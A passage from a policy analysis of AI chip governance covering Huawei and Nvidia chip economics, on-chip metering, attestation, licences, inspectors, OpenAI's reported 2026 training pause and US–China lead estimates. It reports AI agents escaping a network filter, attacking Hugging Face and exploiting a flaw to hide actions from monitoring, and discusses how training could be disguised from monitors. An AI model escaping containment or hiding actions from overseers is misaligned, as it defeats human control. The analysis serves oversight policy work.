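For work limited by memory, the two chips offer equal value per dollar at Huawei's lower price, but Huawei's chip offers nearly 40 percent less at the higher price. For work limited by arithmetic, Nvidia's chip offers more than three times as much per dollar at Huawei's lower price and more than five times as much at the higher one. Foreign customers may pay a different price, since a state-backed supplier can discount a showcase project.

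Buyers of Ascend chips also have to pay for the electricity to run them. Tom's Hardware argues that Huawei's very large linked systems use far more electricity, which will limit demand wherever buyers can get Nvidia or AMD hardware. The extra electricity would be a serious drawback in Egypt, which has struggled with an energy shortfall for years, but less of one in a Gulf state with plenty of cheap power.

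Software is another drawback of Ascends, though how much it matters depends on what the buyer wants to do. A ministry that only wants to run DeepSeek's models can use the code DeepSeek has already adapted for Ascends. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, claims that the software barrier has fallen over the past 18 months because leading developers rely less on Nvidia's programming tools, according to ServerNews. HiSilicon has an interest in saying so, and Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips for most of their training. Egypt's proposed training cloud would therefore have used Ascends for training, the work they do worst.

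Huawei might be able to deliver sooner than Nvidia if Beijing lets it put a foreign customer ahead of Chinese ones. Its 12-month schedule for Egypt looks attractive compared with an Nvidia purchase that has to wait for an American licence. But SMIC takes eight months to produce the chips, which leaves little time for anything else unless Huawei sets aside chips already in production.

These factors make Nvidia the better choice for most buyers who can get its chips, even before counting the risk of American penalties. Huawei's best prospects are buyers who mainly run existing models, have cheap electricity and either cannot get an American licence or don't want to depend on one.

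### How intrusive a feature would have to be

A location check adds almost nothing to the price of a chip. IAPS allowed $1 million for a software-only scheme, which comes to $10 per chip across 100,000 chips, or 0.025 percent of the price of a B300. A check that shows only which country a chip is in also reveals little private information about an ordinary commercial data centre, because the centre's address is usually public.

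Buyers have already accepted conditions more burdensome than location checks. Nvidia requires its cloud partners in Malaysia to provide information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Malaysia has also required permits for American AI chips to leave the country since July 2025, and its data centre industry has kept growing. This is encouraging for supporters of location checks, although much of the growth came from American cloud companies that were never likely to buy Ascend chips.

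Some buyers would object to a location check regardless of cost. An army may not want an American company to record where its computers are, and Huawei's bid in Egypt was for military and surveillance work. A regime that lost only such customers would still cover nearly as much computing power, but would lose some of the users that other governments most want to watch. A data centre that secretly serves a forbidden customer might also avoid the check, though it has less to fear from a signal that reports its country than from an inspector who asks for its customer list.

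A remote shut-off is different because the buyer could lose the use of the machine. Suppose a company needs memory speed and can choose between one B300 for $40,000 and two 950DTs at the higher price, for $64,000. Choosing Huawei costs an extra $24,000. If a shut-off would cost the company only the price of the B300, it should pay that premium when it thinks the chance of a shut-off is above

24,000 / 40,000 = 60 percent.

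A shut-off would probably also interrupt the services that run on the chip. If that raised the total loss to $160,000 per chip, the threshold would fall to 15 percent. At the 950DT's lower price the two options cost the same, so in this simple comparison even a tiny chance of a shut-off would favour Huawei. Electricity, software and the threat of American penalties would raise the threshold. For work limited by arithmetic speed, the company would need about seven 950DTs to replace one B300. At the higher price this would cost an extra $184,000, more than the total assumed loss.

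These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a shut-off could drive away a state that runs important public services on the chips while hardly affecting a company that trains models. The Ascend shortage also protects a one-sided regime by keeping the chips' price high. If the price falls, a smaller risk of a shut-off will be enough to make buyers switch.

The US government can already refuse a country its next shipment of Nvidia chips, so a buyer depends on American goodwill even without a shut-off. The added risk from a shut-off is that this dependence would extend to chips the buyer has already paid for. Offline licensing would probably worry a buyer even more, because a licence can lapse through neglect or a political quarrel, while a shut-off requires a deliberate American decision. Long licences would reduce that worry, but they would also let smuggled chips run for longer.

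### What a Chinese surplus would change

Buyers could switch to Huawei on a large scale only if it had chips left over after supplying China. Bernstein forecasts a Chinese surplus by 2028, but Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output suggest that any surplus that soon would be small by world standards. If Huawei made the equivalent of 2 million H100s in 2028, double what Epoch AI thinks Chinese high-bandwidth memory would allow, and sold a quarter of them abroad, it would export the equivalent of 500,000.

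Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022. If they get the same share of the nearly 100 million H100 equivalents (H100e) that Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, they will receive about 18 million from Nvidia alone. Huawei's exports of 500,000 H100e would then be less than 3 percent of their new supply. But that is still more than twice the computing power needed to match the largest published training run as of September 2025, so an agreement to limit training would have to account for those chips even if no single buyer owned enough to match that run.

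Under Epoch AI's optimistic forecast for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e. If it exported a quarter of those, it would have 14 to 20 percent of the same foreign market if Nvidia's sales there stayed at 18 million, and less if they kept growing. At that point, a shut-off requirement could drive a substantial number of customers away from American companies. A location check would be much less likely to do so, unless Ascends had also become cheaper and easier to use.

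The most likely early customers are data centres that serve Chinese companies. Industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, and the November rule makes it harder for the operators of those data centres to rent out American chips to their customers. Ascends would suit them, since many Chinese companies already have software that runs on Ascend chips. But these operators would be switching because of the rental rule, so their purchases would be poor evidence that governance features in American chips had driven them away.

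Falling Ascend prices in China would be one of the clearest signs of a surplus, especially if Chinese cloud companies could also get their orders without a long wait. With a surplus, Huawei would probably offer tens of thousands of its best chips abroad, with state loans and firm delivery dates, rather than a couple of thousand of whatever it could spare. Beijing can subsidize a first sale as a showcase, so repeat orders would be stronger evidence that customers find the chips good enough to use. To show that governance features drove buyers to switch from Nvidia to Ascend, one would also need to see buyers reject Nvidia chips that have those features while still buying Nvidia chips that don't.

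## OpenAI's 2026 training pause and chip mechanisms as a check on American developers

OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that it had paused training of its most capable AI models, but the public could not check this. Features in the chips could one day provide better evidence. Huawei's growth would hardly make them less useful for this purpose, because OpenAI and its American competitors train on Western-designed chips. However, the most helpful features are years from being ready, and an inspector with access to the company and its cloud providers could do much of the same checking sooner.

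### What the public could see

The pause followed an incident on 20 September. OpenAI was training an agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself, to search a stored copy of the web without access to the live internet. The agent found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running an existing model. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

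OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause had lasted about a week. Anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought the pause was still in force three weeks after it ended.

An earlier pause had already met with scepticism. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It cited its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that online commentators asked what evidence anyone outside the company could see. Some suspected the pause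 was marketing, or thought other developers might start to blame safety for training runs that had gone badly.

Competitors have a particular interest in better evidence of a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public in August, and Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company in that position might agree to stop only if it could check that its competitors had stopped too.

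### Counting what the chips do

The simplest mechanism is a meter that counts how many operations each chip performs. Nvidia's H100 already does this, and also records its memory use, power draw and traffic with other chips. In 2024 the American research organization RAND pointed out that engineers could add logic to cap these counts at a level set by a licence, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so a determined owner might falsify the counts.

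Two purpose-built designs would be harder to cheat. Petrie has proposed scattering small security blocks across the chip, each of which reduces a usage allowance as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Petrie and colleagues later proposed the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which puts a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor every instruction and all data going to and from the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but a single successful attack would defeat it. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this design would slow the chip down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged in April 2026 that such on-chip metering still needed research and development.

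Even a perfect count would be weak evidence of a pause. Suppose a developer with 500,000 H100s uses half for training and half for serving customers. If it stops training and moves the training chips to serving, the total barely changes. If it leaves them idle, their counters stay near zero, which is good evidence that those chips aren't training anything. But at an illustrative $2 an hour per chip, leaving 250,000 chips idle would cost $12 million a day.

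Traffic between chips is more informative, because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to the model. Researchers have trained software to recognize AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. If it were equally accurate on legitimate jobs, it would wrongly flag 50 of every 1,000 of them. Nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise training as other work.

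Reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused in August, would be especially easy to disguise. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring program rewards the better attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make such attempts more likely. Producing the attempts can take most of the computing power, and the meter readings would look much like those from answering customers.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests making a developer's chips spend more than 95 percent of their computation on verifiable work, so that at most 5 percent could go to secret training. Its author guesses that this would make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it unless AI greatly sped up their research. These guesses may be too optimistic for the largest developers. Five percent of 500,000 H100s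 is 25,000, which could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 30 percent of their theoretical speed. This is an eighth of the largest published training run as of September 2025, but six times the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

### Checking which model is running

Workload attestation would give an inspector more direct evidence. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a three-part version meant for both domestic rules and international agreements. First, each chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, the numbers that make up a model, in a form an inspector can retrieve later. Second, the developer keeps enough information about every training run to prove how it produced those weights. The inspector can then rerun a short stretch of the training and check that the results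 match. Third, governments monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can train a model on a large stock of unrecorded chips.

Snapshots would suit a pause well, because a model's weights change during training but not while it serves customers. Before a pause, the developer could register a digital fingerprint of every model it was serving, and it would then have to explain any snapshot that didn't match. Reinforcement learning would be easier to catch this way than with a meter, since the chips generating the model's attempts at tasks have to keep loading new versions of the weights.

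An inspector could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a fraction *f* of the chips take part in a secret run and the inspector checks *n* at random, the chance of missing the run is about (1 − *f*)^*n*. If the developer secretly used 5,000 of its 500,000 chips, or 1 percent, checking 300 chips would miss the run only about 5 percent of the time. If the run used 10 percent of the chips, checking 44 would catch it 99 percent of the time. This assumes that every chip in the run has saved at least one snapshot and that the inspector has a complete list of chips, since a sample can't include chips missing from the list.

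Some of the groundwork for attestation exists. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that current hardware can protect a model's weights without a purpose-built governance chip, but that most systems that keep computations confidential still run on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. Proof that a developer trained a model as it claims is among the least mature mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Shavit's scheme also depends on solving several open technical problems, including how to detect a forged training record.

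CNAS expected the features to take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If serious work began at the start of 2027, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Repurposing the counters in existing chips would be much faster, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends this for domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate. A company that wants others to believe it has paused has good reason to cooperate, but an inspector would still worry most about a company that only pretends to cooperate.

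### Permits that expire

Unlike metering and attestation, which provide evidence, offline licensing can stop the chips. In Petrie's block design, each block checks a signed licence and can shut off an essential part of the chip's circuitry. To enforce a pause, the regulator would stop issuing licences and wait for existing ones to expire.

OpenAI's pause shows how hard it would be to choose a licence length. If its chips had received 30-day licences on 19 September, the day before the incident, OpenAI could have kept training until 19 October, more than two weeks after the real pause ended. One-day licences would have worked, but a regulator would have to renew them for hundreds of thousands of chips every day, and an outage at its offices could shut down services that millions of people use.

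The licence would also have to distinguish between training and serving customers. OpenAI paused only some work on its most capable models, whereas withholding a simple permit stops everything a chip does. A regulator could license training clusters separately, but the developer could then train on chips it had declared for serving customers. Preventing that would also require attestation. Permits therefore make more sense for enforcing a legal order against a company that refuses to stop than for confirming a voluntary pause.

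### Why Huawei hardly matters for this purpose

American frontier developers could hardly escape a rule by switching to Huawei's Ascend chips. They would need hundreds of thousands of them, which Huawei cannot spare, and even DeepSeek struggled to train on them. Because their headquarters and staff are in the United States, the developers also could not easily ignore the US government's warning about using Ascends.

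Ownership of Western-designed chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's dataset at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist in AI chip rental, while Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon. A regulator could therefore learn a great deal about both developers from their five main cloud providers. The 71 percent figure leaves out CoreWeave and includes many chips that other customers rent, so it doesn't measure how much of the developers' computing a rule would reach.

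Chinese chips could still matter indirectly if checks slowed American developers and their Chinese competitors caught up. That possibility is relevant to whether a pause is wise, but it has little bearing on whether chip mechanisms could confirm one.

### The American chips a rule could miss

The Chip Security Act would do almost nothing to check American developers, since it leaves out chips inside the United States. For example, OpenAI has joined a data centre project of about 8 gigawatts in Pike County, Ohio, according to its *Pacing our model development*. The Act would not cover the chips in that project, which has nearly six times Malaysia's entire data centre capacity.

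A domestic rule would also have to cover more than Nvidia's chips. Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that almost 4 million of that comes from Google's own TPUs. A rule for Nvidia chips alone would miss most of what Google uses to train its own models. It could also miss much of Anthropic's computing power, which comes from Google and Amazon, because both companies design their own AI chips.

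Including these chips raises a problem of trust because the developer under inspection may also have designed the attestation feature. Google designed the TPU, wrote its firmware, owns the data centre and trains the model, whereas Nvidia designed the attestation feature when OpenAI trains on an Nvidia chip. Google could build a false report into any of these parts, so an inspector would need to examine the TPU's design and control the keys it uses to sign statements. That is feasible when Google is subject to American law, but it removes much of the advantage of having the chip report on itself.

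The largest gap in checking American developers is the chips that companies already own. These probably came to about 55 million H100e by the end of 2026, and none shipped with a governance-grade attestation feature. Together they have more than 60 times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output, and American developers already know how to use them, so old Nvidia chips are a far bigger loophole than new Ascends. Firmware updates could reach some of the older stock, and its share will fall quickly as Nvidia's output grows. But less than half a percent of it would still be enough to match the largest published training run as of September 2025.

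### Sending an inspector instead

A government that can enter an American company's buildings, demand its records and question its staff under oath may not need reporting mechanisms in its chips. International inspectors may have to rely on technology because a foreign state can refuse them entry, but OpenAI could not keep out a federal inspector with a court order. This is a stronger argument against using chip mechanisms in the United States than any based on what Huawei might do.

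Such an inspector could start with tools that already work. The table shows how *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates five ways of monitoring AI computing.

| Method | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Deployable now | Miss a company's own data centres |
| Electricity monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection | Cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
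| Software that recognizes training | Deployable now if the provider cooperates | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | A customer can split its work between providers |
| Metering built into the chip | Requires research and development | Existing counters are easy to tamper with |

Cloud providers could also warn the government when a customer's use approached a set limit, without reading the customer's data or code. A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes about 460 million H100-hours at 30 percent of the chips' theoretical speed. A provider that warned at a tenth of that amount would do so on the ninth day of a 90-day run. During a pause, however, the provider's records would often show only that OpenAI was still renting the chips, which it may do under a long contract whether or not it trains on them.

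An executive order of October 2023 set a precedent for compulsory reporting by requiring American developers to report training above a certain size. It also covered companies that hosted very large clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government had shown that it could administer such a scheme, but nobody had tested whether companies with a reason to lie would report accurately. As of April 2026, the United States, the EU and Britain still relied on developers' own figures for their computing use.

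People on site can also check things that a chip cannot record. OpenAI would resume only once it had fixed the gap and tested its defences, and even a perfect record of every operation would not show whether it had done so. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot project earlier in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had since patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

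Chip mechanisms could still check hundreds of thousands of chips continuously, while an inspector sees only what the company is doing during the visit. They could also provide evidence to a competitor or foreign government that doesn't trust American inspectors. These advantages would matter most in a long pause that several companies joined on condition that the others did too. For a one-week pause by one company, two or three people with access to its job schedulers (the programs that assign work to chips) would probably be enough.

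### Laws and promises already on offer

None of the existing arrangements gives an inspector that kind of access by right. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with that law and the EU's AI Act, covers models the company has released, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around its overseers. The September pause mostly concerned training and testing inside the company. OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. That would bring the law closer to covering the activities involved in the pause, though the company would still do the monitoring.

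New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Such laws can penalize a developer for concealing an incident, so its statements carry more weight than a voluntary blog post. But neither state's law requires a developer to prove that its chips have stopped training, and a developer might not have to report a voluntary pause at all.

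The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force. An auditor could be very useful during a pause if the company gave it access to live computing records, but the company could also give it a much narrower job, and the government would have no legal means of objecting.

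Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could come closest to confirming a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to them in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator who can see every running job could tell within hours whether training had restarted, and could also judge whether the repairs had worked. But the company decides what the evaluator sees and can end the arrangement. A law could fix this by guaranteeing access and letting evaluators report directly to a regulator. That would take far less time than redesigning chips, although evaluators would still have to trust that the company had shown them all its computers. Chip records and cloud providers' accounts would be most useful for checking whether any were missing.

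### Who would hold the switch

The risks of a chip mechanism depend mainly on whether it can stop a chip or only report on it. A permit system would give whoever issues the permits great power over American AI companies. A president could threaten to withhold permits from a company that had criticized him, or delay permits for a favoured company's competitors. A government that opposed slowing down might also never use the power, even in a real emergency. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to the Los Angeles Times.

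Supporters can reply that the government already has ways to close a data centre, such as getting a court order and sending officers to enforce it. But a court order takes time, requires a public argument and lets the company defend itself, whereas a permit could lapse because an official did nothing. Congress could narrow this difference by limiting the grounds for refusing a permit and giving companies a quick appeal.

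The security risk is harder to remove by law. Nvidia has warned that an attacker could use a shut-off against every chip that has one, and that warning looks more serious after OpenAI's tests. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much of the internet's software. Agents that can do this might also find flaws in the firmware meant to restrain them.

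Mechanisms that only report avoid most of this danger, but a stored snapshot of a model's weights would be extremely valuable to a thief. Storing only a fingerprint of the weights greatly reduces the risk of weight theft, because the inspector can compare it with a registered model but cannot reconstruct the weights from it.

For permits, a regulator could divide the signing key so that, for instance, the Commerce Department and a court both had to approve any refusal. That would make political abuse harder, but an attack on the licensing office, or a breakdown there, would still have the same effect as a refusal. Designers could reverse the default and let chips run until they received an order to stop, but a developer that wanted to keep training could then disconnect its chips from the network before the order arrived.

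## The 2026 dispute over slowing down and the fear of losing a race to China

In the second half of 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower AI development, and President Trump refused because he feared losing to China. His objection applies to any rule that slows American developers and leaves Chinese ones alone, whether the government enforces it with inspectors or with chips. The strength of the objection depends largely on the size of the American lead, which is about two years in chip production but only about seven months in models.

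### From the July letter to the November essay

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the request as preparation for coordinating later. The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories argued that no company or country could slow AI development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

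Washington had already held up some releases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. These delays kept new models from customers, but the companies could still develop the next ones.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that development itself had to slow down. AI systems had begun to speed up work on their own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading company, then agreeing limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually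 coordinating with authoritarian governments. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training, and thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg was the main dissenter among the company heads. ETV Bharat reported that he saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns.

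These endorsements required little of anyone. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This broke no promise, since Amodei had not asked companies to stop releasing models, but it shows how much a developer can do while supporting a slower pace.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for legislation with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The limit would bar a new model significantly more capable than earlier ones from helping to develop future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version. Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian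 states might build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### The handicap objection

Trump had already rejected a slowdown in September, when he said the country would not be "putting on brakes". Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes his reason as "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him. Their objection is that a one-sided rule handicaps the side that adopts it. As a full argument, it has four premises and a conclusion:

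1. A rule that binds only American developers will delay their progress.
2. Chinese developers will keep advancing at their present speed.
3. The delay will be longer than the American lead, so Chinese developers will overtake the Americans.
4. A Chinese lead would do more harm than the delay prevents.
5. The United States should therefore not adopt the rule unless China adopts it too.

Amodei accepts much of this. Kumari reports that he thinks a slowdown longer than the American lead would let Chinese projects move ahead and create a serious national security risk. He thinks a shorter slowdown is safe, and wants tighter controls on chips and stronger protection against model theft to lengthen the lead. Trump's refusal makes sense only if even a short delay would lose the lead, or if he thinks the delay would prevent very little harm.

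In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also thinks the lead is too short but draws the opposite conclusion from Trump. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

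### The cost of a mechanism and the cost of a rule

The claim that a rule will delay American developers combines two effects. The chip mechanism that enforces the rule might slow the chip, fail at a bad moment or make customers distrust it. The rule itself might also require developers to train later, or not at all, and this effect is usually much larger.

Suppose attestation slowed every American chip by 10 percent, which is only an illustration. If the computing power used for frontier training grows fivefold a year, developers would make up the loss in

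ln(1/0.9) / ln 5 ≈ 0.065 years,

or about 24 days. A 2 percent loss would cost less than five days. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar conclusion about safety rules in general. It puts the combined effect of the concrete demands at "maybe 1-2%", compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. That estimate leaves out a pause. A rule that stopped training for six months would cost six months, even if the mechanism enforcing it didn't slow the chips at all.

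The handicap objection therefore applies mostly to the rule itself, rather than to how it is enforced. If Congress required a 90-day wait before a new model could work on its successor, developers would wait 90 days whether an inspector or a chip checked them. Someone who thinks the wait would give China the lead should oppose it in either case. Offline licensing is a partial exception, since an outage at the licensing office could stop work that the rule allowed.

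A location check would barely slow American developers, unlike a delay in training. Answering a short message now and then takes hardly any of a chip's time, and the Chip Security Act doesn't cover chips in the United States. The check helps enforce the ban on exporting advanced chips to China. That ban may reduce American chip companies' sales, but the developers who lose computing power are Chinese. The handicap objection therefore doesn't apply to location checks, and anyone worried about the American lead has a reason to support them.

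### Why a two-year lead in chips is a seven-month lead in models

Nvidia's chips for 2026 have roughly 25 times the computing power of Huawei's. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer with 25 times as much computing power is ahead by

ln 25 / ln 5 = 2 years.

Growth of 4.2 times a year, the rate the Council on Foreign Relations reports, would make the lead 2.2 years. But comparisons of the models give a much shorter lead. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Epoch AI's 2026 figure for open models, which anyone can download, is about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, as Freedom Bunker reports.

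Part of the discrepancy comes from treating computing power as the only source of progress. Developers also improve their algorithms, so the frontier advances further in a year than it would from extra chips alone. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this should put them about 13 months ahead. If computing power growing fivefold a year were the only source of progress, a 16-fold advantage would give them a lead of nearly 21 months. The institute's estimates imply that a year of progress is equivalent to about a 13-fold increase in computing power. At that rate, the 25-fold gap between Nvidia and Huawei amounts to 15 months instead of 24.

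Huawei's yearly output is also a poor measure of what Chinese developers can use, since it leaves out their smuggled, imported and rented chips. The institute's 16-fold figure includes rented chips, which helps explain why it is lower than 25. Neither figure measures how much computing power goes into training, because developers also need chips to serve customers.

The largest correction is for copying. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The institute estimates that this recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, leaving a lead of 6.5 months. That is almost the same lead that Epoch AI observes, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because little is known about how much distillation helps. ChinaTalk suspects that copying in a broader sense recovers somewhat more. A developer a few months behind can read about techniques that already work, buy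 training data that has become much cheaper, and perhaps benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk calls all this "drafting", after the way cyclists save effort by riding behind one another.

Chinese companies use American models on a large scale. Anthropic disclosed in February that it had traced 16 million exchanges to Chinese campaigns, about 13 million to one developer, MiniMax. In September it described an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data reaching developers who train on its models' outputs by 90 to 99 percent. If that reduction lasts, the American lead should grow towards 13 months. But when a model writes software, the customer can still see its code and actions, and Chinese developers can train on those.

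Public release dates may also make the lead look too short. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to its estimate of the lead for this reason.

Better Chinese algorithms could shorten the lead too. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a reliable chokepoint, citing DeepSeek's success in building a strong model cheaply. DeepSeek did achieve a lot with limited hardware, but American companies can adopt the same improvements and have more chips to run them on, so efficiency alone is unlikely to close the gap. Officials at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said in January that China had only a slim chance of catching up and blamed chip controls, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US'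 lead is widening* (2026). One analyst thought the officials were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200.

### How long a one-sided slowdown could last

If American developers stopped completely and Chinese developers kept their present speed, a seven-month American lead would last seven months. At half speed, the Americans would lose half a month of their lead every month, so it would last 14 months. They would make seven months of progress in that time, so they would again gain seven months for safety work. They can gain at most the length of their lead before China catches up, no matter how much they slow down.

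| How one measures the lead | Lead, and most time gained | Duration at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | 4 months | 8 months |
| Chinese models, on average | 7 months | 14 months |
| Developers' computing power, without distillation | 13 months | 26 months |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's yearly output | 24 months | 48 months |

The seven-month row is the best starting point, because it measures what Chinese developers can already build. But it is probably too pessimistic about a slowdown, because it assumes that they would keep their present speed, some of which comes from copying American models. If the Americans slowed to half speed and the Chinese slowed to three-quarters speed as a result, a seven-month lead would last 28 months and gain 14 months for safety work. Even if the Americans stopped completely, the Chinese would have less left to copy as the gap narrowed, so catching up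 could take closer to 13 months than seven.

An American slowdown alone could therefore hardly provide the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. He estimates the lead at 6 to 12 months, and a slowdown that used up all of it would leave the two countries level. He would need Chinese developers to slow down as well, or export controls to lengthen the lead. Lifland's many years are out of reach on every measure in the table.

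The waiting period is much easier to fit within the seven-month lead. Lifland's model predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both delays are shorter than the lead, although the second would use up most of it. Anthropic's 14-day version, if the company kept it throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

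By the same model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may well be substantial in Anthropic's competition with OpenAI and Google, but it uses up little of the American lead over China.

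Limiting computing power would also shorten the American lead less than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months, so American developers who gave up half their chips would lose about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk's author concludes that such limits would erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back from release might shorten the lead even less, since Chinese developers would have to wait longer to copy them. But it would not prevent accidents inside a company, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

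The same conversion shows how much location checks could add to the lead. Smuggled chips may make up about 18 percent of the computing power available to China in 2027. Losing them would set Chinese developers back by about another month, and losing all American-designed chips, including legal and rented ones, would set them back by about five months. Neither loss could be fully achieved by 2027, because location checks do not remove chips already in China. Location checks can therefore offset a short American delay, but not the year or two that Amodei wants.

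### What a race model predicts

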